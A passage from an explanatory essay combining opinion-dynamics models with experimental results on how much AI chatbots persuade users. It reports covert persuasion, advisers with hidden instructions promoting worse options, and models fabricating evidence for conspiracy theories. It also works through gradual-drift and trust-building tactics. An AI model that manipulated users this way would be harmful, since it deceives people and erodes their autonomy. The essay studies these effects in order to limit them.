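The Deffuant-Weisbuch model gave similar results but needed more time, because people hear only one other opinion per round. The population partly resisted if there were fewer than about eight manipulators for 100 people, or if the message crossed the whole scale in less than about 300 rounds. Once the manipulators overcame this resistance, they usually brought everyone to their final position.

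Bautista found much more resistance in three weighted versions, where people trust one another to different degrees and those near the middle of the scale move more easily than those at the ends. The trust weights do not depend on anyone's record, so this is not reputation weighting. In the version with attraction only, even 60 manipulators could not shift the main clusters of 100 people with a bound of 0.05. With a bound of 0.3, it took about 50 manipulators to have much effect.

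The attraction-repulsion version, in which people also move away from views outside their bound, was even harder to manipulate. At the narrow bound, the manipulators had to number more than three quarters of the population. When 100 or more of them crossed most of the scale in 50 rounds or fewer, the average opinion moved in the opposite direction, in some cases to about 0.15. This would protect against a hurried persuader, but only if people do move away from distant views, and Takács and colleagues found little sign that they do.

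### Anchors and other people

The basic example leaves out a user's anchor. With one, a source that always speaks ε ahead produces

x(t+1) = x(t) + βε − λ[x(t) − x(0)].

The user's opinion stops moving at a distance of βε/λ from where it started. With β = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, it stops at 0.45. The bound helps here, because without it a source that kept stating 0.8 would bring the same user to about 0.63.

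With an anchor, limiting each exchange also limits the total shift. If a developer keeps the system's stated position within d of the user's present opinion, the total shift can't exceed βd/λ. But the developer would need to know λ, and the anchor would have to stay fixed. Suppose instead that each conversation lasts ten exchanges and that the user's opinion at the end becomes the anchor for the next. The user who stopped at 0.45 would then be at 0.42 after one conversation, 0.65 after two and 0.76 after three. The eight-week field experiment in the next section offers evidence on whether anchors move like this.

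Other people can also hold a user back, though less reliably. Suppose that after each exchange the user talks to a friend who stays at 0.2 and never hears the source. If the user moves halfway to the friend each time, they never get past 0.3. If they move only a quarter of the way, the third exchange takes them to about 0.316. The friend is now more than 0.1 away, so the user stops listening to them. The confidence bound then helps the persuader, because a friend the user used to agree with no longer holds them back.

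A rival persuader does not guarantee protection either. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) reviews a case with two insincere speakers who have different goals. One is strong, meaning it is penalized little for insincerity, and the other is weak. The weak speaker does better when the strong one is present, because the strong one moves people into the weak one's range.

### Hidden opinions and visible drift

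A finely tuned campaign plan would fail if the source did not know where the user stands, but a message that shifts slowly along a fixed path can work even if it does not know. Suppose a source starts at 0 and raises its stated position by 0.05 per exchange, whatever the user does. It first pulls a user at 0.2 down to 0.15, then pulls them up once it has passed them. By its 17th statement, at 0.8, the user is at 0.75. A slower message also leaves more room for error. At 0.03 per exchange, the gap between the user and each new statement settles at 0.06, so the user could be up to 0.04 further away than expected and still be within the bound of 0.1.

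A source also does worse when it doesn't know about the user's other conversations. In a simulation with 500 people, Glendinning and colleagues compared a speaker that accounts for everyone's influence on a listener with one that considers only the current conversation. The second speaker left people slightly further from its goal.

Users may also notice that the source keeps changing its position, and if they give it less weight as a result, the total shift is limited. In the basic example, the user never passes 0.7 if the weight falls by a tenth after every exchange, and stays below 0.45 if it falls by a fifth. This limit does not apply to users who don't notice the changes or who judge each new statement on its own.

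Users would need to notice the direction of the change more than its speed. Glendinning and colleagues tested penalties for both, in simulations with no confidence bound where people's openness depended on how extreme their own opinion was. A speaker penalized for changing its stated opinion quickly still brought everyone to its goal, after some overshooting. A heavy penalty for changes that a sincere group member would not make did stop the speaker, because a sincere member who already agrees with the group has no reason to move on. By the same test, a sincere source that stated 0.3 to a user at 0.2 might hold its position or come down towards the user, but it would not go on to state 0.35.

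## How far conversations with AI move people

The examples so far used invented values for β, the weight a user gives an AI system, and λ, the weight of the user's anchor. Experiments on AI persuasion give rough values for both. In most of them, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchange messages with a chatbot for about ten minutes, and rate the statement again. Many also include a control group whose chatbot does not try to persuade them. A difference of 10 points equals a belief shift of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

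### The effect of one conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these studies. Nearly 77,000 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok 3 by about 9. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message.

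Larger models were more persuasive, but by only about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by more than that. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would move the user, and had the chatbot choose the reply with the highest prediction from at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points for open-source models. It raised one small model from roughly 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

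Instructions mattered about as much. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving a model personal information about the user, including their starting opinion, added less than half a point. This fits slightly poorly with bounded confidence, because a source that must stay within ε of its listener's opinion should gain a lot from knowing that opinion. However, nobody had told these models to proceed in small steps.

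In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar design to compare AI systems with people. Ordinary members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 13. The researchers then gave the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards, the debaters moved their partners by 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

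The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. A developer who wants a lower β could therefore shorten the system's messages.

These are shifts in what people report believing, and behaviour doesn't always change with them. In the fundraising experiment, an AI system raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found no such effect. Participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody, and gave similar amounts in each case, although they rated the chatbot as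 more convincing than the human adviser. The results probably differ partly because the fundraising chatbot was instructed to raise money, while Cheung's was an adviser.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. But the conversations that change attitudes most are not reliably the ones that change behaviour, and dense information seems to be less effective at changing behaviour than at changing opinions. An opinion model with x as its only variable covers changes in opinion but not in behaviour.

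### Facts, false and true

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mostly from the number of factual claims it makes. In the 2026 experiments, an unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

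The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up". In the 2025 experiments, the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A company that trains a chatbot only to change minds should therefore expect it to make more false claims, without users trusting it less.

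In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue either for or against it. In a separate check, 91% of the theories in the first three experiments were rated false. The table gives the average movement, in points, towards the side the model argued for.

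| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage, although arguments against a theory more often produced very large shifts. With GPT-4o's safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from their theory, while 7% moved that far towards it.

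Telling the model to be accurate cut its effect when promoting a theory by about two thirds, but hardly changed its effect when arguing against one. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's; selected facts without their context can still support a false conclusion.

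GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other models even without any instruction about accuracy. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory, it did so in only about a fifth of the conversations, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. The other models freely invented evidence when allowed to, so GPT-5.2's behavior resulted from one company's choices and could change with the next model.

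These results give a first estimate of β. In the first experiment, people's belief started at 55 out of 100 on average, so a model arguing for a theory could raise it by at most 45 points and one arguing against could lower it by at most 55. If the whole conversation counts as one exchange, β is 0.30 (13.6/45) for arguing in favor and 0.22 (12.1/55) for arguing against. People varied widely around these averages. Costello and colleagues estimate that the gap in final belief between the two kinds of conversation was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further, and frequent users of AI moved less.

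People's private beliefs also differed from what they were willing to share. The share of participants willing to post in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points after they talked with an AI model that argued against it, and rose by about 9 points at most after a model argued for it. In the opinion models, other people hear whatever a person believes, so these models would overstate how far such false beliefs spread.

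### Open and covert persuasion

In all these experiments, people talked with a partner that was plainly arguing for a position. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their earlier view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

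The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, the open conversation would have moved people by about 11 points, in line with the other experiments.

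The covert effect may not be distinguishable from zero. With three groups of about 1,050 people each, chance would commonly produce differences of around 0.04 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce that.

Covert influence can be strong. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and most people still described them as helpful.

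Apart from their secrecy, the two experiments have almost nothing in common. Sabour's participants had asked for advice on the matter in question and presumably had no settled view about fitness trackers. The people in the eight-week experiment already had a political opinion, and the chatbot could address it only when the subject came up. In the models' terms, these participants probably had a stronger anchor and certainly had fewer relevant exchanges.

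The effect also depends on whether the model is instructed to persuade. In the experiments of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model instructed to argue for a side moved people, but the same model giving information in its usual way had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which ordinary conversations with chatbots did shift political views, so the question isn't settled. But most of the effect sizes above come from systems instructed to persuade, and they probably overstate what the same systems do by default.

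### Does the shift grow with distance?

Suppose a user is at 35 on the 100-point scale and the AI argues for 50, 65 or 80. The rules below all give the same shift when the AI argues for 50, but quite different shifts when it argues for 65 or 80.

| Rule | AI argues for 50 | AI argues for 65 | AI argues for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weight of 0.25 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 11.25 |
| Weight that falls as distance grows, keeping the shift level | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
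| Confidence bound of ε = 0.2 | 3.75 | 0 | 0 |

None of the experiments described here ran this comparison. The chatbot usually argues for a fixed stance, and the outcome measured is agreement with that stance, so the chatbot's position is effectively the top of the scale. A user's distance from the chatbot therefore equals the room they have left to move. If people who already agree shift less, that could be because they are close to the chatbot's position or because the scale stops at 100.

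The best evidence on how starting position affects persuasion comes from the 2026 comparison of AI with human persuaders. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among people at the 75th. If AI and human persuaders each had a constant weight, the lead would be proportional to the distance between a person's starting position and full agreement. The figures would fit this if, for example, the two groups started at 30 and 70, which are 70 and 30 points from full agreement.

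Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the pattern may arise partly because people who already agreed had little room to move further. How much this matters depends on where they started, since an average shift of 13 points is possible for someone at 70 but not for someone at 95. The figures also measure the AI's lead over human persuaders rather than its total effect, so they would show a slope even if the AI moved everyone equally and only the human persuaders did worse with opponents.

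Bounded confidence fits the evidence less well. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader. Opponents start more than half the scale away from full agreement, so a model with a confidence bound ε below 0.5 predicts that none of them would move.

The bounded-confidence model could still fit these results, because nobody measured where users thought the AI stood. A chatbot told to defend a stance may begin with concessions and moderate claims, so a user at 40 might place it at 60. The ratings before and after the conversation would look the same whether the user made one large jump or followed the AI up in small steps.

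Other studies disagree on whether chatbots strengthen views people already hold. Smithsonian Magazine reports on an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which American voters talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump. People whose chatbot supported their own candidate also became firmer in their view. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that chatbots lowered people's confidence in their views by arguing against them, but found no sign that arguing in favour raised it. People who are already confident have little room to become more so, so a ceiling effect is the obvious possible explanation here too.

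The results for voters are also a reason not to compare distances across subjects. Supporters of the rival candidate must have been about as far from the chatbot's position as anyone in these studies, yet they moved much less than people discussing policies did. Opinions about presidential candidates are presumably harder to shift at any distance.

Participants in the conspiracy experiments started near the middle, which avoids floor and ceiling effects but leaves little variation in their distance from the position being argued. With a constant weight of 0.25, arguments against a theory should have moved people about 2.5 points more than arguments for it in the first experiment, but they moved people 1.5 points less. In the second experiment, they moved people 1 point more. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the arguments on the two sides may have differed in quality.

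A better design has the AI argue for the middle of the scale. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials of this kind. In the first, 811 Americans gave their opinion on support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4o then tried to bring them to the midpoint. People at the ends of the scale started three steps from the AI's position and had plenty of room to move towards it, while others started one or two steps away. If everyone gave the AI's position the same weight, people at the ends would move three times as far as those next to the midpoint.

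The chatbot reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points, and worked equally well on liberals and conservatives. This figure pools people who started one, two and three steps from the midpoint, so we can't tell from it how the shift varied with distance. Even a breakdown by distance would need careful interpretation, because someone one step from the midpoint can get at most one step closer to it, however persuasive the chatbot is. The control chatbot also had instructions to leave people more confident in their existing opinion, so some of the 20 points may come from the control group's opinions hardening.

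In Walter's second trial, on immigration, an AI, paid human persuaders and a plain text each reduced polarisation by about 10 points from its starting level. The trial had no group without persuasion, and Walter had excluded everyone who started at the midpoint. Some of the remaining participants would have moved towards the midpoint even without persuasion, because people's answers to the same question vary from one time to the next.

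The data don't show whether the shift grows with distance or stays level, but it is unlikely to shrink to nothing within the range these experiments covered. A constant weight is the more cautious assumption for a developer because it predicts the largest shifts from distant positions. It also agrees with the roughly linear relationship between distance and shift that Takács and colleagues found when people influenced each other. The comparison in the table would be more informative than another large experiment in which the AI argues for the end of the scale.

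### How much of the shift lasts

Most of the shift fades, but in the 2025 experiments 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Walter's effect on opinions about Ukraine was also still statistically significant after about a month, in a follow-up survey that participants had no reason to connect with the first.

The 2026 comparison had the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 people rated their attitudes again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children.

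In the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, the remaining shift in opinion shrinks by a fraction λ in each round after the AI stops. If one round is a month, the 2025 results imply a λ of about 0.6, which would leave less than a thousandth of the shift after ten months. The later study found about 14% left, which would require a λ of only about 0.18.

The two studies used different models and issues, and the 14% could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. Even the low end implies a monthly λ of about 0.3, so uncertainty in the 14% alone does not explain the mismatch. A model in which opinions return to a fixed anchor at a single speed seems wrong.

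The rule would fit better with a small change, if the conversation moved the anchor by a seventh of the shift and the rest faded by about 70% a month. About 40% of the shift would then remain after one month and 14% after ten. Two points can't establish this rule, since other curves would fit them equally well, but it suggests how far anchors might move.

The earlier persuader brought a user from 0.2 to 0.76 in three conversations because the anchor moved all the way each time. If the anchor moves by only a seventh of each shift and the rest has time to fade, the user's anchor keeps drifting, but more slowly. It is still below 0.3 after three conversations and takes ten to pass 0.5.

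Nobody has yet properly tested whether small pushes add up over repeated conversations. The eight-week field experiment comes closest, and its tiny effect gives no support to the idea that they add up quickly. But it can't distinguish between people staying anchored to their initial opinions and arguments being too rare or too weak to move them. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

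Corrections can also reverse a shift, at least when they come immediately. In the first conspiracy experiment, the participants who had heard arguments for their theory then learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. A user who never learns of the deception would have only the anchor to bring their belief back.

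### Effects outside the laboratory

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's influence is not visible in elections, where it ought to show by now if AI systems are this persuasive. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet they lost badly and did worse than polls predicted. The covert influence operations that OpenAI described in its first report on the subject attracted almost no real audience.

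Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from AI-generated advertisements, and the experiments found that conversation matters. A party's result also depends on so many other things that a shift of a point or two from AI would be impossible to detect, whichever side it helped.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) covered campaigns that used chatbots to text voters, and Tadepalli cites one that got replies from only 1.7% of the people it contacted. If everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, as in the laboratory, the average shift across everyone contacted would have been 0.22 points. Even that estimate is generous, because most of those who replied soon stopped.

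*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as two steps, in which a person must first receive a message and then accept it. A survey experiment guarantees the first step by paying people to take part. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a later study of 19,145 people, found that current models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. This finding concerns only acceptance, and a campaign with a more persuasive message would still have to get people to read it.

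Most researchers who study AI persuasion seem to separate, in some form, the ability to persuade from influence in the world. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people's exposure to messages varies far more than the messages' persuasiveness, and that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get from someone unpaid. Simon (2026) makes the same distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the laboratory advantage probably does not carry over at present, but adds that current abilities are surprisingly hard to measure. Linch also counts building relationships and directing attention as persuasion, which a ten-minute policy debate does not test.

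Reaching people is difficult mainly for outsiders such as campaigns and foreign governments. A chatbot's developer already has the user's attention, because the user opened the conversation. The eight-week experiment is therefore the field evidence most relevant to limiting deployed systems, and it found an effect of about one percentage point. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

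That conclusion is reasonable for political opinions that users already hold and seldom discuss. It is less convincing for people who ask a chatbot to help them make up their minds. They raise the subject themselves, give it the attention that campaigns struggle to get, and may be only weakly anchored to an initial opinion. The closest evidence is the experiment with the dishonest advisers, which was small and artificial but found some of the largest shifts.

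## Reputation weighting and how people come to trust an AI system

The conspiracy experiments put the AI system's weight, β, at 0.2 to 0.3 for one conversation, but they don't show why people gave it that much weight. In a reputation-weighted model, the weight comes from trust, which people may revise as they see how each source performs. If trust followed accuracy closely enough, users would need less protection, because a system that misled them would lose its influence.

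### Weights of respect

In their 1981 book *Rational Consensus in Science and Society*, the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner interpreted DeGroot's weights as "weights of respect", which each member of a group sets by judging how reliable everyone, including themselves, is on the question. They argued that someone who gives a colleague a positive weight but refuses to move towards the colleague's opinion is acting as if the weight were zero. In the simplest version, the same argument applies after each round of averaging, so the group continues until everyone agrees.

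A common objection is that repeated averaging counts the same evidence more than once. If Ben changed his opinion only because he listened to Ana, then someone who has also listened to Ana counts her evidence twice by moving towards Ben's new opinion.

The averaging also turns the weights of respect into long-run influence. A person's long-run influence is the total they receive when everyone passes on their own long-run influence in proportion to the weights they give. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, with the weights from the first example and long-run influences a, b and c, this means

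a = a/3 + b/2

b = a/3 + b/2 + c/4

c = a/3 + 3c/4.

The first equation gives b = 4a/3 and the third gives c = 4a/3. Since the three shares add up to 1, they are 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11, as before. In matrix form the equations are v = vW, where v is the list of shares, so v is a left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1.

Respect from influential people therefore counts for more than respect from people nobody listens to. But people can also gain influence by being stubborn. Suppose Cleo halves the weight she gives Ben, from 1/4 to 1/8, and adds the difference to the weight she gives herself. Her long-run influence rises from 4/11 (0.36) to 8/15 (0.53), although nobody respects her any more than before. Long-run influence is thus an unreliable measure of reputation, particularly for an AI system that doesn't update its position when users disagree.

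### When a large group learns the truth

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when repeated averaging leads a large group to the right answer. In their model, each person starts with an independent, noisy estimate of some true value. They proved that, as the group grows, everyone's opinion converges to the truth if and only if the long-run influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero.

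The final opinion is an average of everyone's starting estimates, weighted by each person's long-run influence. Suppose 1,000 people make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. If they have equal influence, most of the errors cancel and the final opinion typically misses the truth by about 0.006. If one person has a long-run influence of 0.3, that person's error alone typically shifts the result by 0.06, and adding more people does not reduce that shift.

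The theorem concerns very large groups, and a dominant source can make a smaller group more accurate. If the influential person's typical error were only 0.01, the group of 1,000 would have an error of about 0.005, slightly less than under equal influence. With a million people, equal influence would be much more accurate, with an error of 0.0002 compared with 0.003. An AI system that everybody consults could have a long-run influence of this size, and its accuracy would then limit the group's.

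### Reputation inside a confidence bound

Douven and Riegler (2010), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause model I*, combined reputation with bounded confidence. In the reputation-weighted rule, each person still averages only the opinions within ε of their own, but source j now counts in proportion to its reputation rⱼ:

xᵢ(t+1) = (the sum of rⱼxⱼ(t) over everyone in range) / (the sum of rⱼ over everyone in range).

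*Characteristics of Successful Opinion Leaders in a Bounded Confidence Model*, by Chen, Glass and McCartney, reports that Douven and Riegler found no discernible difference between giving some elite members a higher reputation and weighting everyone equally. Chen, Glass and McCartney then tested a much wider range of reputations, from 1 to 400. Their groups had 198 ordinary members with a reputation of 1 and two opinion leaders whose opinions started at 0.2 and 0.8.

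Raising both leaders' reputations to 50 made consensus harder, increasing the confidence bound (ε) it required from 0.25 to about 0.32. Raising reputations further had little effect on the number of clusters. At ε = 0.2, a leader lost followers as their reputation rose while the other's stayed at 50. A much higher reputation brought a leader more followers than the rival only when the bound was wide, such as 0.35.

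The earlier group of five, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, shows how a high reputation can lose someone followers. With ε = 0.14 and equal reputations, the person at 0.3 moves down towards the first two, all three stay connected, and they meet at 0.2. If the person at 0.3 instead has a reputation of 100, the person at 0.2 jumps almost all the way to 0.3 in the first round, while the person at 0.1, who can hear only the one at 0.2, moves to 0.15. The gap between them is now 0.147, which is more than ε, so the person at 0.15 hears nobody else and stays there.

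In these models, reputation increases a source's influence on people who already listen to it. It has no direct effect on people outside the confidence bound, and it can cut them off from intermediaries who might have brought them within it.

### Trust based on accuracy or agreement

So far each source's reputation has been fixed. A simple way to let it change is

r(t+1) = r(t) + α[F(t) − r(t)],

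where r is a person's trust in the source, between 0 and 1, and α sets how fast it changes. F is 1 if the source's latest answer proved right and 0 if it proved wrong. The source's influence weight then rises and falls with r. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, simulated this rule with α = 0.1. At that speed, twenty right answers in a row raise trust from 0.5 to 0.94, and one wrong answer then lowers it to 0.85.

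The rule needs someone to find out whether each answer was right. When nobody does, a person can still notice whether the source agreed with them:

r(t+1) = r(t) + α[A(t) − r(t)],

where A is 1 if the source agreed with the person's own first answer and 0 if it did not.

This is more sensible than it looks. On a yes-or-no question, if the person is right with probability a and the source with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

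ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate source 62% of the time and with a 60% accurate source 54% of the time. Ranking the two sources by agreement puts them in the correct order, but their agreement rates differ by only 8 percentage points, while their accuracy differs by 20. Someone who is guessing will agree with both sources equally often.

Agreement fails as a guide to a source's accuracy when the source's answers depend on the user's. Suppose a user is 90% sure of their answers to half of all questions, guesses on the rest, and is right as often as they expect, which is 70% of the time overall. The table shows the average level at which the user's trust in each of three sources settles. The last column uses a refinement that Pescetelli and Yeung propose, in which a source that agrees earns credit equal to the user's confidence in their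 own answer, and a source that disagrees earns one minus that confidence.

| Source | Trust based on accuracy | Trust based on agreement | Agreement weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Right 80% of the time, independently of the user | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Always repeats the user's answer | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Under both agreement rules, a source that repeats the user's answers earns more trust than one that is always right. Weighting by confidence narrows the gap but can't reverse it. When the user's confidence in an answer is c, the source that is always right earns an average credit of c² + (1 − c)², while the one that repeats the user's answers earns c, which is at least as much for any c from 0.5 to 1.

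With feedback on accuracy, even a crude form of accuracy-based trust works well. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, took 376 people's probability judgements on 1,200 general-knowledge claims and simulated a community learning whom to consult. In every round, each simulated person picks a claim, consults someone at random, and becomes more likely to consult them again if their judgement was closer to the truth. In a typical run, the correlation between how often people were consulted and their overall accuracy reached about 0.81 after 1,000 rounds. Pooling everyone's experience into a shared reputation made the process faster and more accurate.

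But the simulation reveals the correct answer in every round, which doesn't happen when a chatbot discusses a tax proposal. Even when the answers are available, trust based on accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (Eger, 2013) studies people who start with biased beliefs and give more weight to anyone who has been close to the truth. If all the available sources are biased in the same direction, ranking them by their records can't remove the bias.

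Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated a whole network when feedback is scarce. They created two equally accurate groups, one inclined to expect answer A and the other answer B. With regular feedback, people came to trust both groups about equally. When feedback was rare and the evidence on each question was weak, they trusted members of their own group more. According to *Networks* (2016), a survey of the economics of networks, the likely drawback of such a preference is that opinions converge quickly within a group but move slowly between groups.

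### How doubt about a source produces a soft confidence bound

A listener who reasons by probability would connect reputation and distance, which have been separate so far. Martins (2008), in *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models*, considers a listener who thinks a source knows something about the question with probability p, and otherwise states a number at random. An informed source would probably say something close to the listener's own opinion. A very distant claim looks more like a random number, so the listener concludes that the source probably knows nothing and hardly changes their opinion.

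Suppose the listener's opinion is x, with uncertainty σ (a standard deviation), and the source states s, a distance d away. After hearing the claim, the listener's probability that the source is informed becomes

p* = p f(d) / [p f(d) + 1 − p],

where f is a bell curve centred on zero. If the source is informed, and as uncertain as the listener, the listener should move halfway. The new opinion is therefore

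x + (p*/2)(s − x).

The table gives the resulting shift for σ = 0.1. (An exact calculation gives f a variance of 2σ², which the table uses; Martins's printed formula has σ², which makes the bound narrower.)

| Distance of the claim | Shift if p = 0.5 | Shift if p = 0.9 | Shift if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 0.051 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.109 | 0.145 |
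| 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.088 |

Each column behaves like a confidence bound with a gradual cutoff. The listener begins to consider the source more likely ignorant than informed at a distance of 0.20 for the least reputable source, 0.36 for the middle one and 0.47 for the most reputable. Martins notes that replacing the smooth curve with a step gives the ordinary bounded-confidence model.

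The width of the bound depends more on the listener's uncertainty (σ) than on the source's reputation (p). With p = 0.9, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.02 shrinks the bound from 0.36 to 0.09. In Martins's simulations of 10,000 people, changing p from 0.7 to 0.99 made little difference, while changing σ determined whether the population reached consensus or ended with seven separate opinions. A user with no settled view may therefore accept a surprising claim from a source of only moderate reputation.

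The model might also explain why Takács and colleagues found no sharp bound between students. At p = 1, the weight is the same at every distance, which is plain averaging. Participants who had no reason to think their partner was answering at random would have been close to p = 1.

The listener can carry p* forward as the source's reputation for the next question. Trust then depends on agreement again, even though the listener reasons correctly from their assumptions. If an AI system starts with p = 0.5 and makes three claims on different questions, each 0.1 from the user's opinion, its reputation rises to 0.91 without anyone checking the claims. A later claim 0.3 away then moves the user by 0.114, more than three times the 0.034 it would have moved them at the start. A persuader could therefore widen a user's bound by first making claims close to the user's opinions on other questions. Unlike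 the small steps described earlier, this tactic would leave no record of shifting positions on the topic that mattered.

The user in this example wrongly assumes that the system formed its views independently. A user who suspected the system of tailoring its answers would learn little from its agreement.

### How people judge advisers

People weight advice partly by trust. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, found that participants discounted advice less when it came from an expert rather than a novice, and when they were unsure of their own answer. It is harder to determine what people base trust on when nobody has told them who the experts are.

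Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with a task in which participants glimpsed two boxes of dots and judged which contained more. They stated how confident they were, heard a recorded adviser's opinion and then answered again. The researchers controlled what the advisers said, so they could separate the effect of an adviser's accuracy from the effect of agreement with the participant. In their second experiment, with 46 participants, the four advisers covered every combination of being right about 80% or 60% of the time and agreeing with the participant about 80% or 60% of the time.

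Half the participants learned after each question whether their final answer was right. They trusted accurate advisers more, but when two advisers were equally accurate, they preferred the one who agreed with them more often. Participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. Accuracy still had some effect on how much they changed their answers, though less than agreement did. They may have noticed which advisers agreed with them when they felt sure, but not used this when they filled in a questionnaire.

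A third experiment, which analysed 48 participants, varied when advisers agreed with participants while keeping the advisers' overall accuracy and agreement equal. Participants without feedback most trusted the adviser who tended to agree when they were already confident, while those with feedback most trusted an adviser who tended to agree when they were right but unsure, which is when support is most useful.

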